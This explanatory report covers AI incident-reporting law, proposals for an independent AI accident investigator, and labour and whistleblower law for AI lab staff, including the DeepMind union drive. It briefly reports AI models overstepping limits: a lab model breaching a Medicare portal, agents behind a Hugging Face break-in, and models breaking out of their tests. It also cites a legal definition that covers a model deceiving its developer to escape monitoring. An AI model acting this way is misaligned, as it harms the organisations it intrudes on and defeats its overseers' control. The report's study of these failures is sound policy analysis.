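| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents: without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff, under the whistleblower directive |
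| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Nothing | The Department of Labor would receive complaints of retaliation | Employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations |

Whether a failure is reported also depends on how the law defines an incident. In California, critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a lab losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably fell outside the definition. Even if it had qualified, the law would have required a report to California's government, not Australia's.

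European law defines serious incidents more broadly, to include serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice gives labs five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the reporting duty applies to models on the European market, and how far it covers a model that a lab uses only internally, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, is unclear.

California gives its strongest whistleblower protection to a small group of lab employees, those whose job includes managing catastrophic risks. They may warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger, even if the lab has broken no law. Large labs must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on their reports. An engineer outside this group who comes across the same danger must rely on older state law, which mainly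 protects reports of illegal conduct. Aviation's ASRS does not restrict reports by job, so a mechanic can report a hazard in the cockpit.

The EU directive covers far more people. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Employees can also go straight to the authorities. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason. Since August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act, but an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule may have no protection.

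No U.S. federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a crime or a substantial danger to public safety. In the meantime, existing securities law may help some people. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its employees have had federal protection if they report that the company has misled investors, which could include making false statements about safety.

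None of these laws gives an agency the NTSB's job. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027, while the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and fine its developer, so a lab that reports an incident gives evidence to the body that may punish it. Pilots distrusted the FAA's reporting scheme in 1975 for the same reason.

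Australia's government has promised a new regulator that can impose "significant penalties", including on companies that don't report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also recommended exploring legal protection for AI developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. It modelled this protection on an existing Australian rule that restricts how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber attack. Such protection would bring Australia closer to ASRS if it protects individual employees from their employers as well as companies from the state.

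### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, with the NTSB as one of its models. More recently, Chatzipanagiotis has called for independent investigation authorities in Europe. Senator Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would instead, in his description, require independent auditing and oversight. Auditors check a lab whether or not anything has gone wrong, rather than starting from a failure and looking for its cause as accident investigators do.

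The United States has tried a body of this kind for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major attacks. It published a report that sharply criticized Microsoft for failing to prevent a Chinese intrusion into government email. But it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and it had no permanent, independent members like the NTSB's. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. An AI investigator would need powers and independence set by law to avoid being cut short in the same way.

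Australia also planned a board to carry out "no-fault incident reviews" of cyber attacks, according to an Australian Parliament document, and gave it a legal basis in 2024. The board could be adapted to cases like the Medicare breach faster than a government could create a new agency. The regulator that Albanese has promised would instead enforce rules.

So far, outside investigators have worked on a lab's terms, whereas an airline can't choose which maintenance records the NTSB reads. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risks, to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, and they published 91 pages. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period included many of the key events but not the agents' activity on the German wiki. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the two groups any other information.

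The companies also decided for themselves how to respond while they investigated. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training after models broke out of their tests. But OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model by 28 August, two days after the outside analysis appeared. In aviation, the FAA makes such decisions, and it can ground an aircraft type while the NTSB looks for the cause.

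An AI investigator would need a law that defines which events labs must report and requires them to save the model, its instructions and its logs. The investigator would have an advantage over the NTSB, which can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft, because it could run the saved model many times in a copy of the original situation to see how often the model misbehaves. These reruns may not match the original exactly, since websites change and a model can respond differently each time.

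Qualified investigators would be hard to find because most people who understand frontier models work for the labs. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set clear skill requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents, according to Information Age. The NTSB's party system could partly solve the shortage. If lab staff had a union or another elected body, the investigator could admit it as a party alongside the company, and engineers could explain a failure without going through management. They would still have an interest in the outcome, as pilots do, especially if they had built the model or owned shares in the lab. The investigator would need enough experts of its own to judge when the company and its staff were both wrong.

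### Contracts that restrict speech

Employees who want to report a problem may also have signed a promise to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose even their vested equity, which for many people was worth more than their salary. The papers they signed when they joined required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, which usually means only a promise not to sue. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its tender offers.

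Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report appeared, Sam Altman called the clause embarrassing and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The threat may have kept people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out, since those who said nothing did not lose their shares.

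DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism applied from researchers' first day. Liguori, who made the ban public in 2026, told Steinhorn that no other frontier lab had a clause as restrictive. A retroactive amendment would also release people who signed years ago from the ban. Until DeepMind makes one, former staff have to guess whether the company would sue them over an interview or a conference talk.

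The law overrides some of these promises. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop the employees it covers from making protected reports. In Britain, where many DeepMind researchers work, a contract can't prevent a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, such as telling a regulator about a crime or a danger to someone's health. But a researcher who tells a journalist that the company tests its models too little may not meet the legal conditions for protection. Few employees can work out on their own whether the law would protect them, and a union could give them a lawyer to ask before they speak.

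## What labour law lets staff bargain and strike over

A union needs bargaining power to delay an unsafe model, and labour law limits how it may use that power. In the United States and Britain, a lab must negotiate with a recognised union over pay and hours, but not over whether to train or release a model. Staff have more room to bargain over what happens to employees who refuse to work on a model.

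### What American employers must negotiate

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers in the United States, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces it. The Railway Labor Act, which Congress extended to airlines in 1936, covers pilots instead. It lets captains join unions even though they direct a crew, but it forbids a strike over a new contract until federal mediation has failed and a cooling-off period has ended.

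Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. According to the NLRB (2026), a federal appeals court in May partly enforced an order against a Vermont software company that had fired four employees over acting together, which included making and sharing a spreadsheet of their salaries.

Mutual aid normally means the employees' own interests as workers. In 2004 the board refused to protect nurses who had called a New York State hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. In 2023 the board ruled that section 7 can also protect advocacy for people who aren't employees, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted in its review of that year. But the person in that case was a former colleague who wanted to come back.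 The board reasoned that workers who help others can expect help in return, and AI lab staff are unlikely to get that from strangers whom a model might harm.

Staff who criticise a product in public also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A researcher who published an open letter calling a model unsafe could lose legal protection for the same reason if the letter didn't connect the danger to the researcher's own job.

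Once staff have a recognised union, the employer must negotiate in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". On these compulsory subjects, the union may hold out until talks reach deadlock and may then strike. Other lawful subjects are voluntary, which means the union may propose them but may not insist on them. If it strikes to force an agreement on a voluntary subject, it breaks the law and the strikers lose their legal protection.

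In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court limited which business decisions an employer must bargain over. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a disagreement over its fee and had dismissed its employees there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of this decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. It gave "product type and design" as an example of a business choice too remote from employment for compulsory bargaining.

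A lab could probably argue successfully that its training data, length of testing and release date are product design decisions. The board hasn't even settled whether employers must bargain over layoffs caused by AI, according to the law firm Felhaber, and layoffs affect staff far more directly than a release does.

But a union could insist on bargaining over rest after a night on call, bonuses that don't depend on a launch date, and limits on discipline for refusing a task. These are all ordinary terms of employment, and each would make it easier for an evaluator to deliver bad news.

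### Who can join, and what strikers risk

The act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or assign work to others, or who holds one of several similar powers. It gives them no right to join a union. Some team leaders at a lab may meet this test. A researcher who only advises junior colleagues probably doesn't, but one who can effectively recommend a dismissal does.

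The courts also exclude managers, meaning people who make or carry out company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and how it graded and admitted students. If an AI lab gave a panel of evaluators the power to stop a release, as a captain can stop a flight, it could likewise argue that they had become managers and lost the right to unionise.

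In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that American companies may permanently replace employees who strike over pay or other terms. Replaced strikers lose their jobs but are not dismissed; they stay on a list and can return when suitable posts become vacant. Employees who strike over an employer's unfair labour practice, such as firing an organiser, can have their jobs back even if the company has filled them. Employers also may not punish staff in advance for striking. An older NLRB page cites a ruling against a company that had picked out likely strikers for layoff.

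If researchers are as scarce as Alexander and Lovely think, permanent replacement is a weaker threat at a frontier lab than at most workplaces. It would still frighten the many engineers whose jobs a lab could fill within a few months.

A lab could dismiss staff for a research strike, because the act doesn't protect employees who refuse part of their job while drawing full pay. Staff would have more protection if they stopped work altogether.

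Under Section 502 of the labour statute, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment are not on strike, so a no-strike promise in their contract doesn't prevent them from stopping. The Supreme Court read this rule narrowly in *Gateway Coal* (1974). Miners in Pennsylvania had walked out because the company brought back foremen who had falsified records of the airflow underground. The Court held that the union needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger, not just an honest fear. It also held that the union, by agreeing to send disputes to an arbitrator, had implicitly promised not to strike over them.

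### Two hundred researchers refuse a training run

Suppose 200 researchers at an American lab refuse to start a large training run until an outside group has evaluated the plan. They have no union contract yet. Whether labour law protects them depends largely on how they refuse and what they ask for.

| What the researchers do | Does the National Labor Relations Act protect them? |
|---|---|
| Refuse the run but carry on with other work | Probably not, because this is a partial strike |
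| Stop all work and demand only the outside evaluation | Doubtful, because the danger is to the public and the evaluation is a business decision |
| Stop all work and demand a rule against punishing anyone who refuses an unevaluated run | Probably, but the lab may hire permanent replacements |
| Leave a building where a cooling fault has released toxic gas | Yes, if they have objective evidence of the gas |

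The 200 researchers who demand only the evaluation meet one condition of section 7 because they are plainly acting together, but they would struggle to show that they are acting for their own protection as workers. They might argue that a catastrophic model would kill them along with everyone else, but no court has ruled on that argument. Section 502 would be a poor basis for it because the danger must exist at the place of employment. Objective evidence would also be hard to find, since there is no model to test before the run.

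The researchers are in a stronger position if they ask for a rule against punishment, because the lab must bargain over discipline. The lab could then offer the outside evaluation voluntarily to get everyone back to work. A court might still decide that the dispute was really about the run. The researchers' case would be stronger if the lab had already disciplined a colleague for refusing.

If 30 of the 200 are supervisors, the lab could dismiss those 30 at once without breaking the act. They probably know best how to start the run, so their absence would hurt the lab, but they would be taking the greatest legal risk. Whistleblower laws might separately protect any of the 200 if starting the run would be illegal.

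A union contract could make it harder for staff to refuse work over safety, because American union contracts usually include a promise not to strike while they are in force. The union would need to negotiate an exemption for safety refusals, or a clause letting an arbitrator suspend a disputed training run for a few days while deciding whether the refusal is reasonable.

### The optimistic reply

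The LessWrong post that proposed a resignation pledge gave several of these rules as reasons to doubt that a union could work. Unions can't make a company bargain over its strategy, team leaders may be unable to join, and employers can replace strikers. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, largely disagreed in a detailed reply on X. The post's author added a link to the reply and came to think a union was more feasible.

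A lab and a union may agree on anything lawful, including model safety. *First National Maintenance* doesn't prevent a lab from promising an outside evaluation before every large training run. The promise would bind the lab until the contract expired. The lab could then refuse to renew the promise, and the union couldn't lawfully strike to keep it.

Some unions have won a say over technology. Felhaber cites an American dockworkers' contract that bans fully automated equipment and a Las Vegas contract that requires employers to bargain over any decision to introduce AI. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes an agreement at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, that requires management to notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools. These unions were protecting their members' jobs from technology their employers wanted to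 use. A lab's staff would be asking for a say over what the lab sells, which affects its revenue more directly. Still, the contracts show that employers will share decisions they could legally have made alone.

A union can also get a voluntary term by trading a pay demand for it. It can lawfully strike over pay, and the lab may find it cheaper to end the strike by promising outside testing than by granting a large pay rise. But the union's pay demands would have to be real, and its members would have to accept less money in return for the safety term.

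Other participants in the LessWrong discussion pointed to clauses that unions commonly negotiate, such as one that allows dismissal only for just cause. Employers can dismiss most American employees for almost any reason, so this clause alone would give an evaluator much of the job security that an airline captain has. In *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, Anne Lofaso, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, told Bloomberg Government that gains in contracts tend to create political pressure to extend them to other workers.

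Staff have reason to be cautious about taking a case to the NLRB, because its majority changes with the presidency. Its general counsel issued a memorandum in August 2026 aimed at precedents from the Biden years. Student workers at Stanford withdrew their union petition to avoid giving the board a chance to overturn the ruling that lets such students organise, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. AI researchers who brought a test case over model safety would run the same risk, since a defeat would bind staff at every other lab.

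Companies are also contesting the board's powers in court. Perkins Coie (2026) lists a constitutional challenge by SpaceX among the main cases of 2025. OnLabor reports that the board later dropped charges against SpaceX after concluding that it had no jurisdiction over the company.

### Compulsory recognition in Britain

If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order recognition. In May Google declined to voluntarily recognise the DeepMind staff's two unions for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The unions applied to the CAC on 12 November, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports.

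The CAC has to decide which employees the union would represent. Bot Mutiny puts the DeepMind group at about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. Deciding who is included can take months. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went to a CAC hearing in October because they and their employer couldn't agree whether to include managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

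A simple majority of those who vote now decides the ballot. Until the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the rule, the yes votes also had to equal at least 40% of the whole group, which would have meant 480 of DeepMind's 1,200. If only 500 vote, 251 will be enough. A union that wins so narrowly would be legally recognised but might struggle to hold a strike.

If staff won union recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), Google would have to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind argues that its contracts and technologies fall outside bargaining, and it is right that the CAC cannot force the company to negotiate over them. But British law lets the two sides bargain over more if both agree, so the company could still choose to discuss them.

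Courts can also interpret the three subjects broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled that the airline Jet2 had to negotiate with its pilots' union over rosters, which Jet2 had tried to keep out of the talks. Because rosters concern hours, this gave pilots some control over fatigue. An AI union could negotiate limits on night shifts during a training run on the same basis, but not longer testing of a model.

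### What British staff can strike over

A British union can call a strike without recognition, so what it may strike over is limited by the legal definition of a trade dispute rather than by the CAC's three subjects. An employer can sue a union for organising a strike unless the dispute is between workers and their own employer and relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. The union must also win a ballot and give the employer notice. It is unfair dismissal to sack someone for taking part in a lawful strike, so British strikers are better protected than Americans are under *Mackay Radio*.

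Two older cases suggest how a court might treat a strike at DeepMind. In 1977 a union of BBC staff threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute was political. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said the union could have had a trade dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. In 2003 the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they disagreed with the school about what work it could require of them.

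The DeepMind organisers want a right to refuse some projects, which is very close to the term Denning described. A strike for that right would have a reasonable chance of being lawful, but a strike to make Google cancel its military contracts would probably be unlawful. A later judge in the House of Lords warned that a union can't turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term. If staff went on strike for the right to refuse, Google would therefore try to show that the military contracts were their real target.

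Under the notice rule, a union that secretly organised the research strike some DeepMind staff have considered would lose its legal protection. If the union gave notice, Google could withhold pay and refuse to accept partial work.

British law goes further than section 502 on one point. An employee may take appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In 1999, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public. An evaluator who refused to release a model that would help users make a weapon could rely on this. The 200 researchers probably couldn't, because a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months isn't an imminent danger.

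Since 30 October 2026, unions have also had a legal right of access to workplaces to recruit members. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that employers that keep refusing can face fines of up to £500,000. Google has agreed to let Prospect, a union separate from the two at DeepMind, meet its British staff in person and online. A Google spokesperson said the company did this to comply with the new law (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Meta signed a similar agreement in September. Access lets a union recruit at labs where staff have not yet organised, but the employer still doesn't have to negotiate.

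### Staff on visas

Many AI researchers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to the employer that sponsored it. Labour law protects them as it protects citizens, and striking doesn't breach the visa under immigration rules. The danger is dismissal, because they would then normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, while a complaint to the NLRB can take years.

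A sought-after researcher could probably find a new visa sponsor within 60 days, though it would most likely be a competing lab. Changing employers can also delay an application for permanent residence by years. A union contract could reduce this pressure by requiring the lab to give several months' notice before dismissal and keep the researcher employed during that time.

Visa rules would make it harder for a lab to replace strikers with workers from abroad, because an employer that applies to hire H-1B workers must declare that there is no strike in that occupation at that workplace.

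In Britain a skilled worker's visa also depends on a sponsor, and someone who loses the job usually has about 60 days to find another. Researchers on a Global Talent visa can change employers freely and keep their right to work after a dismissal, as a pilot keeps a licence.

### Agreements across companies

*Unions for AI safety?* considers strikes at several AI companies at once. Competition law would be less of an obstacle to these than it may seem, because American law has largely exempted workers who act together in their own interest since the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Employees at three labs could therefore strike at the same time for the same terms.

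To strike lawfully, staff at each lab would need a dispute with their own employer. American law forbids a union to strike against one company to put pressure on another. British law forbids sympathy strikes, so DeepMind's staff couldn't walk out just to support researchers at Anthropic's London office.

Unions' exemption from antitrust law weakens when they join with companies to restrict competition. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had combined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. If a union persuaded three AI labs to promise one another not to start a large training run for six months, a court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to limit output, which the union's signature wouldn't make lawful.

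Labs could more safely sign a common clause protecting staff who refuse unsafe work, because this is a term of employment and American law allows several employers to bargain jointly with a union. The union could also ask each lab separately to promise outside testing. It should not promise one lab that it will impose the same terms on that lab's rivals, because the Supreme Court held in 1965 that a union loses its antitrust exemption by making such a deal.

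No American lab has to bargain jointly with other labs, because the law requires an employer to negotiate only with its own employees. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* explores bargaining across a sector and boards that set standards for an industry. The institute is concerned with how employers use AI on their workers, so lawmakers who wanted a sectoral agreement to cover model testing would have to add that subject themselves. They could exempt the agreement from competition law in the same statute.

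## What AI lab staff have won and lost by acting together

AI lab staff have never had a union contract to enforce, so they have relied on petitions, public letters, resignations and threats to leave. They have changed several contracts and political decisions this way, but have had much less visible effect on how labs train their models or when they release them.

| Where and when | What staff did | What they wanted | What happened |
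|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | An end to Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage | Google let the contract expire |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | The return of Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed as chief executive | Altman returned within five days |
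| Google, 2024 | Dozens protested, some with sit-ins | An end to a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government | Google fired 50 people and kept the contract |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees signed a letter | Safe ways to warn about AI risks | California passed some similar protections in 2025 |
| Google and OpenAI, early 2026 | More than 1,000 signed a letter | Limits on military use of their models | OpenAI renegotiated its Pentagon contract |
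| Google, April 2026 | More than 600 signed a letter | No classified military work | Google signed a contract within days |
| Several labs, July 2026 | More than 1,200, including executives, signed a letter | US government support for tools that could slow AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigned and some colleagues agreed in public | Different conditions for AI research | Publicity, but no known concession |
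| OpenAI, September 2026 | Researchers criticised a pro-AI political group | An end to OpenAI's resistance to regulation | OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group |

### Google's military contracts

Google's leaders at first defended Project Maven, which the Pentagon used in choosing targets. About two months after the staff letter, they announced they wouldn't renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, credits the staff with forcing this decision.

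The decision also cost Google little immediate revenue, though Maven might have led to bigger contracts. Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, then took in about every 35 minutes. Giving that up was enough to calm thousands of engineers. Google's staff got their own company out of the programme but did not stop it, because the Pentagon found other suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), while Obsolete names Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments.

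The military disputes of 2026 began at Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful use", and the company insisted on ruling out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Trump administration cancelled the company's government contracts and declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label the administration had previously applied only to foreign companies.

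Before the talks failed, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to keep refusing the same demands, in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It had about 225 signatures when The Decoder reported on it and eventually more than 1,000, most of them from Google. After Anthropic sued over the "supply-chain risk" label, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

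OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract within hours of Anthropic's talks failing. On 3 March it said it was renegotiating to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Staff had objected to the original deal, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT over it, so the staff can't take all the credit. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the contract, but her resignation became public only after the renegotiation had begun. The company replied that its agreement already ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Michigan Public, 2026).

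Google's staff tried again in late April, while the company was negotiating its own contract. More than 580 people, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google couldn't monitor how the Pentagon used its models on networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google signed the contract within days and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

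Under this contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that Google couldn't enforce either limit. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful government use. OpenAI's contract seemed to give a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of it. If Bullock is right, staff and customers together won a firmer guarantee from OpenAI, which Google's staff alone did not win from Google.

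Far fewer Google employees took part in 2026 than in 2018. The Maven signatories were nearly 5% of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000. When Google made the 2026 deal, about 600 employees had signed the April letter, or about 0.3% of a workforce of roughly 190,000. The 2026 signatories included senior AI researchers, who are harder to replace than most employees, but their managers could see that few colleagues had joined them.

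Google had also made organising harder. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never clearly told staff about the Pentagon negotiations, and a DeepMind researcher said some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter. Years of layoffs had made people more cautious.

Refusing the Pentagon could also hurt Google's business much more than it had in 2018, when Google lost one small contract. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Google could expect similar treatment if it refused. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, so the Pentagon would probably still have had a capable model without Google.

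### The return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. More than 90% of the staff eventually signed, a far larger share than in any other campaign at an AI lab.

Microsoft had promised to hire all of OpenAI's staff, so they could resign without fear of being out of work. Investors were also pressing the board, and Altman's return rescued a share sale that would make many employees rich. Staff who wanted to delay a profitable model would have none of these advantages. Investors would probably oppose them, and a competitor that offered them jobs would want them to build models just as quickly.

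Staff power also worked against a possible check on the company. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to humanity, not to shareholders, so it could in principle put safety ahead of profit. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. People still dispute how far safety concerns motivated the dismissal, and the staff may have been right that the board handled it badly. Even so, the episode shows that a united workforce can overrule its company's directors, and a union that powerful could oppose caution as well as demand it.

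### Letters and lobbying on AI policy

Only 13 people signed the June 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and all four of the current OpenAI employees among them withheld their names. The signatories asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism over risks, to encourage open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed.

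OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism in May, after Vox exposed it. California's 2025 law lets some lab employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, but it doesn't protect them if they go to the press. The letter helped put these ideas in front of legislators, but its separate effect is hard to judge because the Vox report had already drawn attention to the problem.

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter of July 2026, had a hundred times as many signatories and a more modest request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan,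 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause yet.

Because executives also signed the letter, it is poor evidence that staff can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. It did help with the fear of slowing down alone, because staff from several labs jointly told the government that they wanted a way for the labs to slow down at the same time.

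Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon urged researchers at AI labs to consider calling for "different conditions". Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly confirmed parts of the criticism and kept their jobs, which suggests that the company tolerates a good deal of dissent. Their support made the warning harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion.

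Staff may have had more influence over OpenAI's politics. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington. That source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, so the complaint gives their account some support.

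OpenAI's leaders had other reasons to change course. The company told Curi that its policy positions were driven by what it saw in its own technology and how fast the technology was advancing. People close to the labs said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence the details. The dropped donation to the political group is easier to connect to staff, because researchers had openly criticised the group, but public hostility to AI was also growing.

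On 1 October, about a day after news of the dropped donation, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance for dissent is limited. The three may have endangered legitimate secrets, but their colleagues had no independent ruling on whether OpenAI was punishing a security breach or an unwelcome opinion. If a union contract had allowed dismissal only for just cause, the three could have asked an arbitrator to review OpenAI's evidence.

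### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Staff at DeepMind in London began organising that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. They particularly objected to Google's agreements with the American and Israeli militaries.

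The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that their two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, had earlier applied for legal recognition at Google UK. In May 2026, DeepMind said that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union.

In the spring of 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98% said yes. Only union members took part (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), though several headlines announced that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The union hasn't published how many members it has there. The yes votes would represent fewer than a tenth of the staff it hopes to represent if 100 people voted, and about half if 600 did.

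The organisers want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects. They also want Google to restore the pledge it removed and to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI. One researcher hoped a union could win a place in the company's reviews of ethics and deployments, or even on Alphabet's board. A place in deployment reviews would bring the union closest to the safety role of a pilots' union, because the union could object to a hurried release as well as to a military customer.

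Early in May the unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them or agree to talks. DeepMind's leaders declined in a letter of 19 May but offered to meet through the conciliation service Acas, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The offer gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend by agreement (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Without an extension, that period would have ended in mid-June, but the unions did not apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) until 12 November.

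John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said DeepMind's management had left the talks to its personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one. Organisers told Steinhorn that management had first argued that unions were undemocratic, but had since been reluctant to fight the union hard, especially after Sofia Liguori revealed the company's lifelong ban on criticism.

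Reports differ on how close a ballot is. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would soon vote in a union election. In mid-November, Bot Mutiny reported only that the unions had asked the CAC to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, which staff expected within months. Neither gives a date for the ballot or mentions a CAC order for one. The British government's guide, *When the union applies for statutory recognition*, says that the CAC must first accept an application and that the employer can challenge it, so applying does not guarantee a ballot. The CAC has probably not yet ordered the ballot that the organisers expect.

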